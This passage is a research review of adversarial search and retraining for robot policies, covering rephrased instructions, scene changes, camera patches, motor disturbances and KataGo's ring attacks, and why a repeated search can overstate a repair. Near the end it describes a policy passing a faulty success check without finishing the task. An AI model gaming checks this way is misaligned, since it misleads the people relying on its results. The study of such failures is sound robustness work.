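GR00T's gains also came with a loss on the original wording, where success dropped from 77.0% to 64.8% after training on Q-DIG and to 46.6% after training on ERT. The averages partly hide this loss because the original instruction is only one of the seven they include. If the three other kinds of wording are equally common in use, the Q-DIG copy does worse overall than the original policy once more than about 62% of commands have the original wording. For the ERT copy, the threshold is about 22%. Having only five or six demonstrations per instruction may have contributed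 to the loss, but it can't be the whole cause because π₀.₅ had the same number and lost almost nothing.

### Possible explanations

Srikanth and colleagues expected Q-DIG to train better policies because its instructions are more varied, and they regard this as partly confirmed. The GR00T results fit this idea, but the OpenVLA-OFT results don't. Q-DIG's training set covers nearly all the styles, so it should have prepared OpenVLA-OFT for ERT's commands better than ERT's set prepared it for Q-DIG's. Difficulty doesn't explain the asymmetry either, because the original OpenVLA-OFT succeeded about equally often on the two sets (66.2% and 63.9%).

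Another possibility is that Q-DIG's held-out instructions are too similar to its training instructions. Q-DIG writes new instructions by altering earlier ones, so a held-out instruction may differ only slightly from one the policy trained on. That would raise the policy's score on unseen Q-DIG instructions without raising it on ERT's. The instructions share few word sequences on average, but some pairs could still be close. One could test this by comparing each held-out instruction with the nearest one in training and checking whether success declines with distance.

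Training runs also vary by chance, and the cross-table gives only one result per cell, so the collapse of OpenVLA-OFT after training on rephrasings may be a run that went wrong. Success was about as low on the original instructions, which were in the training data, as on unseen rephrasings. The overfitting that Srikanth and colleagues suspect would usually leave success high on training examples. The policy seems instead to have become worse at the tasks regardless of wording. Repeating the run with another seed would be an easy way to check whether the collapse was due to chance.

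### Whether the search was worth its cost

Rephrasing needs no rollouts, whereas six rounds of Q-DIG test 60 instructions per task, several times each. The extra rollouts are worthwhile only if the resulting policy is better.

On SimplerEnv, with five tasks, training on rephrasings helped OpenVLA-OFT most. Its success on unseen adversarial instructions rose from 37.0% to 60.5%, compared with 54.3% after ERT and 52.2% after Q-DIG. The same model did badly in LIBERO after training on rephrasings.

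Srikanth and colleagues point out that Q-DIG moves into first place if one task, opening the top drawer, is left out, with 63.6% against 61.5% for rephrasing and 57.2% for ERT. They suggest that Q-DIG works best when the original policy is reasonably good at the task, and the original policy often confused this one with similar tasks. But if the five tasks count equally, the averages imply that the Q-DIG copy opened the top drawer only about 7% of the time, compared with about 57% for the rephrasing copy and 43% for the ERT copy. The other two sources largely fixed a problem that Q-DIG did not, which is a poor reason to drop the task. The suggestion also fits poorly with the LIBERO results, where Q-DIG had its clearest overall advantage on GR00T, the weakest of the three models.

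Across the four comparisons, rephrasing was best on SimplerEnv, level with the searches on π₀.₅, between them on GR00T and far behind on OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO. Adversarial instructions are clearly useful for exposing failures, but the evidence that they make better training data than ordinary paraphrases is much weaker and depends heavily on the collapse of rephrasing on OpenVLA-OFT.

The comparison would be fairer with a test set that none of the three generators produced. Srikanth and colleagues already had such a set, the commands that their study's participants wrote for the SimplerEnv tasks.

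### The same test with scenes

Zhao and colleagues, a largely overlapping group, built a similar table for changes to the scene. They compared random scenes close to the default settings, a search that only maximizes failures (CMA-ES), and their own search, Q-DEG, which also rewards variety. Each method had 3,200 rollouts. The policies trained on their own successes in 80% of the scenes that each method found, and the remaining 20% served as test scenes. The changes in success, in points, were:

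| Model and training source | Default scenes | Unseen random | Unseen CMA-ES | Unseen Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀-FAST, random | −28.2 | +10.3 | +10.6 | −3.6 |
| π₀-FAST, CMA-ES | −14.2 | +8.6 | −3.1 | −17.9 |
| π₀-FAST, Q-DEG | −7.2 | +19.6 | +1.9 | +1.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, random | −1.4 | +26.0 | +6.8 | +3.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, CMA-ES | −9.5 | +12.5 | +2.5 | +8.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Q-DEG | −2.4 | +21.9 | +30.0 | +21.9 |
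| π₀.₅, random | −12.8 | +0.6 | −5.6 | +23.8 |
| π₀.₅, CMA-ES | −4.8 | +6.0 | +14.2 | +32.4 |
| π₀.₅, Q-DEG | −2.8 | +10.7 | +3.0 | +43.8 |

The evidence for the varied search is stronger here. Training on Q-DEG improved every model on every set of altered scenes, which neither alternative did. The clearest case is OpenVLA-OFT, which gained 30.0 points on CMA-ES scenes without training on any of them. The two searches found similar numbers of usable scenes for that model, so the amount of data doesn't explain the advantage. But the gain on CMA-ES scenes was only 3.0 points for π₀.₅ and 1.9 for π₀-FAST.

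Zhao and colleagues think the other methods' data lacked variety, so the policies overfit to a few kinds of failure. That would explain the policies' poor results on scenes found by other searches. It less clearly explains why training on CMA-ES scenes barely helped OpenVLA-OFT, and slightly hurt π₀-FAST, on unseen scenes from CMA-ES itself. If those scenes cluster around a few settings, a policy trained on most of them should at least have done well on the rest.

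π₀.₅ was the only policy for which sampling evenly from the whole permitted range yielded enough successes to train on, and the method worked fairly well for it. After training on these scenes, π₀.₅ averaged 75.7% over the default scenes and the three test sets, compared with 80.9% after training on scenes from Q-DEG, 79.1% on scenes from CMA-ES and 68.7% on random scenes near the defaults.

When a physical arm reached for a bowl, the search method used to find training scenes affected where the arm went. In one task, the policy trained on CMA-ES scenes often stopped to the lower right of the bowl, while the original policy, given the same number of extra training steps, drifted to the upper right. The policy trained on Q-DEG scenes moved towards the bowl more consistently.

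A third example concerns patches, which are printed patterns that confuse a robot's vision. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained OpenVLA's image encoder to resist patches from one method and tested it on patches from two others. The failure rate fell about as much against one of these as against the patches used in training, and a little over half as much against the other.

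### Failures found on the old policy

Srikanth and colleagues report searches only on the original policies, not on the retrained ones. Zhao and colleagues also took their test scenes from searches of the original models. The cross-tables therefore measure how well retraining removed weaknesses in the original policies, including some that a different search had found.

Such a test may favour any retrained policy, because a search selects wordings that cause failures in one particular set of weights, and a copy with slightly different weights might fail on other wordings instead. But some wordings are evidently difficult for more than one policy. Karnik and colleagues refined instructions using only the failures of one model, 3D-Diffuser, and the same instructions also sharply reduced the success of another, GR-1.

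Retraining can also create weaknesses that these test sets were not built to find. OpenVLA-OFT became worse at plain rephrasings after training on Q-DIG, so a search of the retrained policy might well have started with those. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further for image attacks by including adaptive ones, which take the defence into account. It reports better robustness overall, but also limits on which attacks its defence covers.

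## Improvement against other kinds of perturbation

Reworded commands are a single perturbation type, whichever program writes them. A policy that handles reworded commands from several searches may do no better when the camera has moved or a motor is weak. Transfer across perturbation types means that training on failures of one type improves success under another type that the training data doesn't contain. The previous section's notation, g(A → B), still applies, but A and B now stand for perturbation types instead of searches.

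Many studies report gains in "unseen" conditions that are new in some other respect. Suppose engineers have retrained the mug policy on thick handles:

| Test | What is new |
|---|---|
| Picking up a thick-handled mug from a different table | The scene |
| Hanging a thick-handled mug on a hook | The task |
| Picking up a mug with an even thicker handle | The strength of the perturbation |
| Picking up an ordinary mug in dim light | The perturbation type |

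Only the last row tests transfer across perturbation types. Even there, the strength of the perturbation matters, because most policies cope with a mild one. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) added noise to a robot arm's movements at many settings. Two VLAs lost between 9 and 70% of their ordinary performance on average, depending on the setting.

### Weaknesses with a shared cause

Retraining on one kind of failure could plausibly reduce another kind when both have the same cause. Suppose a robot has one fixed camera and one on its wrist, and its policy mostly ignores the wrist camera. Glare on the fixed camera, a hand in front of it and a knock that moves it would all cause failures. Training on glare might teach the policy to use the wrist camera, which would help in all three cases but not when the policy misunderstands an instruction.

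The benchmark *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) separately tests seven types of perturbation: object layout, background, lighting, camera view, the robot's starting pose, instruction wording and image noise. Its results therefore show which types a method helps with. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) used it to test a VLA that describes its movements relative to a frame of reference chosen from what it observes, instead of in fixed coordinates. The largest gains came with moved cameras and changed starting poses, which both alter the geometric relation between what the robot sees and how it has to move. With reworded instructions, the VLA succeeded 80.1% of the time, slightly less than the best earlier model at 81.5%.

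By contrast, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports that its training method made a VLA much less fragile under visual changes, but that wording and the robot's starting pose remained separate weaknesses. Neither method trains on found failures, so these results only suggest where a repair might transfer. The pattern may also differ between models. When Xiao and colleagues rotated the camera image by 30 degrees, one of their two VLAs kept about 41 percentage points more of its performance than the other.

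Training against one type of perturbation can also make a model worse under another, as Tramèr and Boneh showed for image classifiers in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019). They proved that in a simple statistical model, increasing robustness to some types must reduce robustness to others. In experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, no classifier trained against several types at once matched the classifiers trained against each type alone.

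A mug policy could face a similar conflict. Training on blurred images might teach it to find the handle by colour, which blurring preserves but coloured light changes. The proof doesn't apply directly to robots, which can use several cameras and correct their movements as they go.

### Repairing a combination of perturbations

Several conditions often change at once. If four perturbations each left a policy with 80% of its performance and their effects were independent, together they would leave it with 41%. Xiao and colleagues tested 12 VLAs on three combinations in simulation. Their score measures how much of its ordinary performance a policy keeps, so 100 means no loss and 0 means that it never succeeds:

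| Combination | π₀.₅ | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | Average of 12 VLAs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy movements, changed starting pose | 43.0 | 52.4 | 14.1 | 16.5 |
| Noisy movements, resized target object, shifted image, changed camera height | 17.7 | 3.5 | 17.6 | 8.5 |
| Eight changes, including noisy movements, background, light direction and blocked parts of the image | 4.9 | 0.9 | 7.7 | 2.9 |

X-VLA did best under the first combination and third-worst under the second, although both include noisy movements. A good score on one combination therefore didn't predict a good score on the other. Engineers also can't repair every combination separately, because the 11 factors that Xiao and colleagues vary form 55 pairs and 165 triples, not counting different strengths of each change.

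For the repair, they chose π₀.₅ and the second combination. They collected 56 scenarios in which none of the 12 VLAs had succeeded, and used 45 for training and 11 for testing. The two sets shared no tasks or scene configurations. Each training scenario appeared in five versions, one with the original settings of the four perturbations and four with one setting changed. Software replayed movements until it had 50 successful demonstrations of each version, 11,250 in all, which showed that the training scenarios were possible even though every VLA had failed in them.

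On the 11 held-out scenarios, the repaired policy scored 31.8 points higher than the original. The gains ranged from 26.1 to 45.2 points across the six abilities that the scenarios test, such as spatial reasoning. This is good evidence of transfer to new scenes and tasks, but not to new perturbation types, because training and testing used the same four perturbations, with settings drawn from the same lists.

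The other two combinations would have been harder tests. The first adds a changed starting pose, and the third adds five kinds of change that the repair data didn't contain. Xiao and colleagues report no results for the repaired policy on either.

The score is also relative to success in ordinary conditions, so it can rise even when success under perturbation does not. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time in ordinary conditions and 20% under perturbation keeps 25% of its performance. If retraining lowered its ordinary success to 50% and left the 20% unchanged, it would keep 40%, and the score would rise by 15 points. The gain of 31.8 points is therefore in the share of ordinary performance kept, not in success rate. Since π₀.₅ had never succeeded in these scenarios during the original tests, its score probably started near zero, in which case the repaired policy still lost about two thirds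 of its ordinary performance.

### Why the LIBERO-Plus data helped less

Xiao and colleagues also trained π₀.₅ on the data that comes with LIBERO-Plus, which changes one thing at a time, but this raised the score by only 10.9 points. According to *See What Matters* (2026), that dataset contains over 20,000 successful demonstrations, nearly twice as many as the repair used, so a lack of data doesn't explain the smaller gain.

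The two datasets differ in more than whether perturbations occur together, although Xiao and colleagues present the result as an advantage of training on diagnosed combinations. The seven types in LIBERO-Plus include moved cameras but not noisy movements, so the test included at least one perturbation that was missing from the LIBERO-Plus training data. The repair data also came from scenarios selected in the same way as the test scenarios.

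The 10.9-point gain may therefore be more interesting for transfer across types, since some of it could have come from practice with other perturbations, but it could equally have come from the moved cameras alone. One could test whether combinations make better training data by applying the same four perturbations one at a time in the same 45 scenarios and collecting the same number of demonstrations.

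### Random and adversarial disturbances

Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, trained policies for three simulated walking robots on recordings of an expert controller. They then compared three ways of continuing the training, each with a million steps of reinforcement learning: under normal conditions, with random disturbances, or with adversarial disturbances.

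A disturbance makes each motor stronger or weaker than intended:

executed command = (1 + δ) × intended command

A motor with δ = −0.3 delivers 30% less than the policy asked for. The limit is 30% in either direction for the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah, and 50% for the four-legged Ant. Random disturbances draw δ evenly from this range. Adversarial ones come from an evolutionary search for values that most reduce the original policy's reward. On the scoring scale, 0 is a robot that moves at random and 100 is the expert:

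| Robot | Additional training | Normal test | Random test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | None | 111.1 | 62.9 | 13.7 |
| Hopper | Normal | 88.5 | 78.5 | 16.7 |
| Hopper | Random | 102.5 | 95.8 | 57.4 |
| Hopper | Adversarial | 84.3 | 89.3 | 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah | None | 96.6 | 75.0 | 12.1 |
| HalfCheetah | Normal | 92.7 | 73.4 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah | Random | 93.7 | 82.7 | 51.7 |
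| HalfCheetah | Adversarial | 89.7 | 73.8 | 55.3 |
| Ant | None | 119.9 | 86.6 | −21.0 |
| Ant | Normal | 127.7 | 103.4 | 32.9 |
| Ant | Random | 134.2 | 104.6 | 56.2 |
| Ant | Adversarial | 130.0 | 99.6 | 91.6 |

On all three robots, policies did best against a given kind of disturbance when they had been trained on that kind. Adversarial training also improved the Hopper's score under random disturbances, from 62.9 to 89.3. On the other two robots, it did no better or only marginally better in the random test than additional normal training.

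The rows for normal training are a control that most repair studies lack. Normal training, which included no disturbances, raised the HalfCheetah's adversarial score from 12.1 to 41.0, about two thirds of the gain from adversarial training. For the Ant, it produced almost half the gain. The search had tuned the test disturbances to the original policy, so any retrained policy may score better against them.

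### The case for random variation

Training on random variation requires no search, and it may prepare a policy for weaknesses that no search has targeted. It also can't make a policy overfit to the failures that a particular search tends to find. Automatic domain randomization, which Akkaya and colleagues used to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, relies on a broad range of random variation.

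The results of Ayabe and colleagues partly support the argument. Of the three kinds of additional training, random disturbances gave the best scores in both the normal and the random test on every robot. If every episode is either normal or adversarial, random training gives a higher average score than adversarial training unless adversarial episodes make up more than about 41% of the total for the Hopper, 53% for the HalfCheetah and 11% for the Ant. Motors seldom fail in exactly the most harmful pattern, so random training looks like the better choice for the Hopper and HalfCheetah. On the Ant its advantage is small, so adversarial training protects against the worst disturbances with little loss in normal episodes.

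The comparison uses equal numbers of training steps but doesn't count the simulation needed to search for adversarial disturbances. Counting it would favour random training further. But random sampling covers disturbances to a few motors much more easily than the many settings of a manipulation scene. There, the varied search of Zhao and colleagues mostly beat random scenes near the default settings with the same search budget.

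Neither comparison tests a type of perturbation missing from the training data. A policy trained only on random changes to motor strength, for example, has had no practice with a slippery floor. Whether random variation prepares a robot for such surprises depends on which types of perturbation its designers thought to vary.

### Disturbances that change during an attempt

In the experiments above, δ stays fixed throughout an episode, as it might with a worn motor. Ayabe and colleagues also trained policies against disturbances that an algorithm recalculates at every step, within the same limits. After three million steps, the scores were:

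| Robot | Test disturbance | Original policy | Trained on fixed disturbances | Trained on changing disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Fixed | 13.7 | 81.5 | 69.6 |
| Hopper | Changing | 11.8 | 73.0 | 85.1 |
| HalfCheetah | Fixed | 12.1 | 75.1 | 64.2 |
| HalfCheetah | Changing | 35.2 | 51.1 | 61.7 |
| Ant | Fixed | −21.0 | 118.5 | 103.1 |
| Ant | Changing | 72.1 | 49.6 | 97.1 |

Most of the robustness carried over to other kinds of perturbation, but the Ant robot is a clear exception. Training it on fixed disturbances raised its score against them by almost 140 points but lowered its score on the closely related problem of changing disturbances from 72.1 to 49.6.

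One possible reason is that the search kept finding similar weaknesses, and the policy learned a constant correction for them, such as pushing harder with one leg. That correction would be harmful when the weakness was in another leg. Training on changing disturbances avoided this problem on the Ant and helped against both kinds of disturbance on every robot, but it reduced the HalfCheetah's normal score from 96.6 to 70.1.

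### Patches in the camera image

Printed patches offer a test of transfer between disturbances that all enter through the camera. Xu and colleagues retrain only OpenVLA's image encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers for the rest of the model. Training minimizes

½‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½‖E(v′) − E₀(v)‖²

where v is a clean image, v′ is the same image with a patch, E₀ is the original encoder and E is the new one. The first term keeps the encoder's output for clean images as it was. The second makes its output for a patched image match the original output for the clean one. To add variety, the training program discards its current patch every 1,000 steps and starts again from random noise.

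The defence almost eliminated the effect of patches of random noise. Across four groups of LIBERO tasks, these patches raised the original model's failure rate from 25.3% to 46.7%. After retraining, the model failed 27.2% of the time with such a patch and 26.8% without one. Patches designed to cause failures remained effective. On the group of long tasks, the retrained model failed in 91.2% of attempts with the kind of patch used in its training and in 97.4% with another kind.

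Random noise is a weak test of a defence because, like a weak search used to test a repair, it can miss the failures that remain. If Xu and colleagues had tested only random patches, their defence would have looked nearly perfect.

### Moving a defence to another task

Zhang and colleagues asked whether a defence learned on some tasks protects a policy trained for others. They subtract an encoder's original weights from its weights after adversarial training, and add the difference to the encoder of another policy:

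θ_new = θ_target + (θ_robust − θ_source)

This works only if the encoders have the same structure and starting weights. The second policy needs no training on patched images.

When they combined the updates from two groups of tasks, plain averaging did worse than using the better update alone. The two updates pointed in almost unrelated directions, so they partly cancelled, and the average was about a quarter shorter than a typical single update. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the average direction but stretch the update to the average length of the originals. For OpenVLA-OFT, with patches on both of its cameras, the success rates were:

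| Tasks | Defence | No patch | Patches tuned to the undefended policy | Patches tuned to the defended policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | None | 97.2% | 22.2% | – |
| Goal | One borrowed update | 93.0% | 87.2% | 72.6% |
| Goal | Two borrowed updates, stretched | 97.2% | 95.4% | 81.2% |
| Goal | Training on the same tasks | 96.4% | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Long | None | 93.2% | 10.0% | – |
| Long | One borrowed update | 90.2% | 68.6% | 34.6% |
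| Long | Two borrowed updates, stretched | 92.4% | 79.4% | 46.6% |
| Long | Training on the same tasks | 92.6% | 85.2% | 43.8% |

On a physical arm with four tasks, the transferred defence raised success under printed patches from 20.3% to 45.8%, almost matching the 48.5% achieved by training on the target tasks. Without patches, the undefended policies succeeded 68.0% of the time.

The last column shows results for attacks that started from scratch against each defended policy. On the long tasks, these attacks cut the success rate of the best borrowed defence from 79.4% to 46.6%. More than half of its apparent gain remained, but testing with only the old patches would have considerably overstated its strength.

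Moving to a new task was much easier than moving to a new kind of patch. On OpenVLA's Goal tasks, a borrowed defence trained against one patch method gave 59.2% success against that method but 2.0% against a method that targets the model's attention. SARF, a different training method, gave 72.4% and 71.8% respectively. SARF comes from the same research as the attention-based patches, so its 72.4% against the other method is the more notable result.

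The tasks all use the same encoder, which may explain the difference. Correcting how the encoder handles one patch helps in every task, but another kind of patch can disturb it in a different way. Xu and colleagues found some protection against patch methods not used in their training, so a gap as large as the one between 59.2% and 2.0% isn't inevitable.

### The cost in ordinary conditions

*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021), an early warning about such training, argued from theory and experiments that it gives controllers characteristic defects: brief errors, persistent biases, and errors confined to particular situations. These can matter more than a slight loss of accuracy in an image classifier, because even a brief error may make a robot hit something.

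Later results show that the loss of ordinary success can be small but varies widely. Zhang and colleagues' stretched average of the two updates did not lower OpenVLA-OFT's success on the Goal tasks, but it lowered OpenVLA's by 4.8 points on its Goal tasks and π₀'s by 5.2 points on its long ones. Adding the two updates in full proved too strong. OpenVLA-OFT's ordinary success fell to 86.4% on the Goal tasks and 76.8% on the long ones, and it was also less robust than with the stretched average.

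A small average increase in failures can also hide a larger one on some tasks. Xu and colleagues report a minor increase in failures on clean images, about 1.5 points on average, but the failure rate rose by 5.3 points on one group of tasks and fell by 4.1 on another.

How often training applies disturbances also matters. Ayabe and colleagues compared a schedule that steadily raises this probability, q, with one that adjusts it after each evaluation by

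Δq = η(R̄ₙ − R̄ₙ₋₁)

where R̄ₙ is a running average of the policy's score and η sets the size of the adjustment. Disturbances become more frequent while the policy improves and less frequent when it gets worse. They matched the two schedules so that training involved the same average amount of disturbance. After three million steps, the normal scores were:

| Robot | Steadily rising q | Adjusted q |
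|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 76.5 | 97.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 88.7 | 93.0 |
| Ant | 123.7 | 130.8 |

The adversarial scores differed by less than 3 points, so the adjusted schedule preserved more normal performance with almost no loss of robustness. The Hopper result is less reliable, though, because its normal score with the adjusted schedule was 100.2 after one million steps, 75.0 after two million and 97.5 after three million. If training had stopped at two million steps, the same schedule would have appeared to harm normal performance. When Ayabe and colleagues repeated the experiment with different learning algorithms, the Hopper's normal score fell from 107.6 to 73.6 even with the adjusted schedule, while the other two robots improved.

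These results show that adversarial training need not seriously harm a robot's ordinary performance. They don't settle whether the more specific warning from Lechner and colleagues is right, because success rates and total rewards don't measure the errors those researchers described. For example, retraining could leave a robot arm's success rate at 97% but make the arm jerk whenever a shadow crosses the table.

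## How a policy can pass a search without becoming more robust

After a repair, engineers can run the same search again, and a sharp drop in failures looks like proof that the policy has become more robust. *ARES* (2026), a method for retraining language models, interprets its results this way. Its search found vulnerabilities at a rate of 63.5% in the original model and 4.3% in the repaired one, and the paper concludes that the repair was comprehensive. But the drop has another possible explanation:

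1. A search reaches only some of the conditions in which a policy fails.
2. Retraining changes the policy's behaviour mainly in conditions close to the ones that the search found.
3. The same search therefore finds fewer failures the second time.
4. Other failures remain, and retraining may have added new ones, so the search overstates the improvement.

The repair may still have helped. The argument is only that the second result is a poor measure of how much.

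### An example with 100 conditions

Suppose a robot meets 100 conditions equally often, and its policy always succeeds in 80 of them and always fails in 20. Search A can reach 12 of the failures. It can't reach the other eight, perhaps because it varies the handle's shape but not the lighting. After retraining, the policy succeeds in all 12 but fails in three conditions where it used to succeed, and A can't reach those three either.

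| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that A can reach | 12 | 0 |
| Failures that A can't reach | 8 | 11 |
| True success rate | 80% | 89% |

Search A no longer finds any failures, although the true number has only fallen from 20 to 11. It would also find none if the repair had fixed six of the eight unreachable failures as well, which would put true success at 95%. The same is true if retraining had broken 15 conditions instead of three, which would put true success at 77%, lower than before the repair.

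The same search can also understate a gain. If the repair fixed nine of the 12 failures A had found and all eight that A had missed, and caused no new ones, A's count would fall by 75% and the true count by 85%.

### Go programs attacked by new opponents

The clearest experiment on repeated search comes from the board game Go. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) studied KataGo, then the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo plays far better than any person, but earlier researchers had trained an opponent that beat a 2022 version in 97% of games. This opponent loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. Training such an opponent is a kind of adversarial search, because the opponent plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns which moves make it lose.

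KataGo's developer added positions from this attack to the training data, and the original opponent stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues then trained two new opponents. One used a different version of the ring, and the other used an unrelated trick in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The developer added positions from both, and Tseng and colleagues trained another opponent against the result:

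| Opponent | Wins against the December 2023 version | Wins against the May 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Ring attack, trained on 2023 versions | 65% | 3% |
| Two-stone trick, trained on the December 2023 version | 91% | 0% |
| New ring attack, trained on the May 2024 version | Not reported | 75% |

KataGo examined fewer possible continuations per move in the games against the two-stone trick than in the others.

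If KataGo had been tested against only the two older opponents, the retraining would have looked almost completely successful. The new opponent took less than 1% of the computation that had gone into KataGo, or about 9% counting the earlier opponents it was built on. When KataGo searched 16 times as much per move, the new opponent still won 56% of games. It also won 35% against the December version at that setting, so at least part of the weakness existed before the retraining and the earlier opponents had not exposed it.

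Tseng and colleagues also alternated attack and repair for nine rounds. In each round, they retrained KataGo, with 18% of its training games played against the latest opponent, then trained the opponent against the new version. The final KataGo beat every opponent from the earlier rounds but lost 59% of its games to the last one, which it had not trained against. An opponent trained separately, without access to the intermediate versions, won 81% of games when KataGo searched little but only 4% when KataGo searched eight times as much. Repeated training made KataGo harder to attack but did not remove the weakness.

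The repeated search could also make KataGo look more robust than it was. The opponents in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly, but the final opponent beat the versions of KataGo from those rounds too, which suggests that the earlier opponents had got stuck during training.

### How a board game differs from a robot

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be a favourable case for robustness. The program is superhuman, the rules limit what an opponent can do, and robustness need not conflict with ordinary play. By this reasoning, robot policies should be harder to make robust than Go programs.

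Go is a harsher test in other ways too. A Go opponent responds to every move and can steer the game towards a weakness, whereas a thick mug handle stays the same throughout a rollout. Anyone who knows KataGo's weakness can exploit it in every game, but a kitchen robot will only occasionally meet the mug it handles worst. Go also has exact rules and an unambiguous result, so researchers don't have to deal with impossible tasks, faulty contact physics or unreliable success checks. The new opponent's 75% win rate therefore can't be used to estimate how often a repaired robot would fail.

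### Walking robots attacked again after retraining

Retraining had a similar outcome in an earlier experiment with simulated humanoids, *Adversarial Policies* (2019). It cut a known opponent's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but new opponents trained against the retrained policies won at least as often as the first one had before retraining.

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first tested a simple controller for a simulated four-legged robot against a learned adversary. The adversary could push the robot's body with up to 100 newtons in each direction, but they deliberately allowed sideways pushes from one side only. It made the robot fall, and they retrained the controller against it. A new adversary, free to push from both sides, made the robot fall again, mainly by pushing from the side that had been off limits to the first. In a related experiment,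 a second round of retraining made the robot more resistant to pushes from both sides.

They then tested a much stronger controller, which had helped a team win a competition for robots in underground environments. This time the adversary could change the robot's commands, add errors to its estimate of its own orientation, and push its feet. During retraining in simulation, the controller faced the adversary 5% of the time. New adversaries could not make the retrained controller fall. Orientation errors of up to 3 degrees could topple the robot before retraining, but afterwards it withstood errors of up to 5 degrees, both in simulation and on the physical robot. Retraining changed its average error in following speed commands by no more than 0.008 m/s on four kinds of terrain.

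This is a counterexample to the Go result, although a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. Each run of this search tends to settle on a single way of attacking, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee finding every weakness. The adversaries also never altered the 208 terrain-height measurements that the controller receives. *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) offers some further support, since in the training runs where its repair had worked, the policies also held up against newly trained adversaries.

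In a more recent and less successful robot study, *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote attacks and defences for a simulated car and a simulated humanoid over eight rounds. The car's third defence got it to its goal in all five matches, but in the next round an attack aimed at that defence caused a collision. With defences, the humanoid reached its goal in only 11 of 90 attempts against attacks that had stopped it when undefended. The agents changed the software around the robot but not its walking policy, so the study tests a different kind of repair from retraining. It also had only one run for each robot.

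### How well the argument holds

The quadruped experiments strongly support the claim that a search reaches only some failures. Four standard push tests never made the simple controller fall in 1,000 trials, while the learned adversary made it fall every time. Only three of 100 volunteers, given five minutes each, made it fall. Altering the commands, the orientation estimate or the forces on the feet alone did not make the stronger controller fall, but altering any two together did, so a search limited to one perturbation type would have found no failures in it.

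The claim that retraining mainly changes behaviour near the found failures is less certain, because different failures can share a cause. After Majumdar and colleagues retrained a policy on blue light, it also improved under red and green light. But even when failures share a cause, a policy retrained on some of them may not learn to handle the rest. Most of the successful Go attacks used some version of the ring. A person who can defend against one version could almost certainly defend against the others, but KataGo trained on many examples and still lost to new versions.

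A larger or more capable model might learn the general rule, but ability at the task was not enough for KataGo, which was already superhuman. Tseng and colleagues found the same weakness in a program that used a different type of neural network. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, whereas a VLA has also learned from images and text about the wider world, which may help it recognize that a thick handle is still a handle. The evidence on repaired VLAs is mixed. In tests by Srikanth and colleagues, training on instructions found by one search helped some models but not others on instructions found by a different search.

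Repeating the search can also widen its coverage if it missed the remaining failures by chance. In the 100-condition example, suppose A could reach every failure but had only a 60% chance of finding each one. If the repair had not fixed the eight failures that the first search missed, a second search would find about five of them, and the chance of finding none would be less than one in a thousand. But if A can't vary the lighting, repeating the search will never reveal a failure caused by dim light. Training against several different adversaries helps more, as the swaps between runs in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* showed.

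Retraining does not always reduce the number of failures found. A drop is likely when engineers retest the old failures, but a new search on the repaired policy can still find many, as the Go experiments showed. Running the same search again is therefore worthwhile, because finding many failures would clearly show that the repair has not solved the problem. If the search finds few, engineers still need to find out why.

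### Five explanations for a search that finds nothing

The policy may have memorized the found cases. It might grasp the thick handle from its training data but drop a mug whose handle is 1 mm thicker. Engineers can check this by changing each repaired case in small steps. If success drops suddenly close to the training case, that suggests memorization, since a more general grasp should work on a wider range of handles.

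Retraining can also move failures outside the search space. Suppose the search varies only the mug's handle, and the repaired policy learns to pick up every mug by the rim. It would pass the search but fail with a mug under a low shelf. A search over a wider range of conditions would find this failure, and running the old policy in the same conditions would show whether it is new. The quadruped's original controller was already vulnerable to sideways pushes, so its weakness to pushes from the second side was not new.

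Sometimes the repaired policy still fails in some conditions, but the search no longer has a useful signal to guide it toward them. If the policy succeeds in every sampled condition, a search for the lowest success rate has no basis for favoring one condition over another. In the fourth round of the Go experiment, an opponent that won only about 3% of its training games showed no sign of improving. It learned better when Tseng and colleagues started its training against a version of KataGo that searched much less per move and then raised the difficulty.

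A well-known form of this problem in image classifiers is gradient masking. Many attacks use a model's gradients, which indicate how changing each pixel would affect the output. If those gradients are zero or misleading, the attack fails and the model appears robust. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in classifiers that were trained on voting data and were often completely certain of their answers. In *Keep It Real* (2025), one defence performed well against attacks that used its own gradients, but its accuracy collapsed under attacks that did not need them. A different search method can reveal the problem by finding many failures where the first found none. For a robot, the second method could measure how close each attempt came to failing, for example by how far a mug slipped in the gripper, instead of counting only successes and failures.

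A policy can also learn to satisfy the success check without completing the task. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the checks for 142 tasks in three simulated benchmarks and confirmed 61 defects, 40 of which caused the check to count an incomplete task as a success. In one task, the robot had to place a mouse on a stand. The check passed as soon as the robot sent the command to open its gripper, even though it was still holding the mouse 21 cm above the stand. Reinforcement learning could reward a policy for this behaviour.

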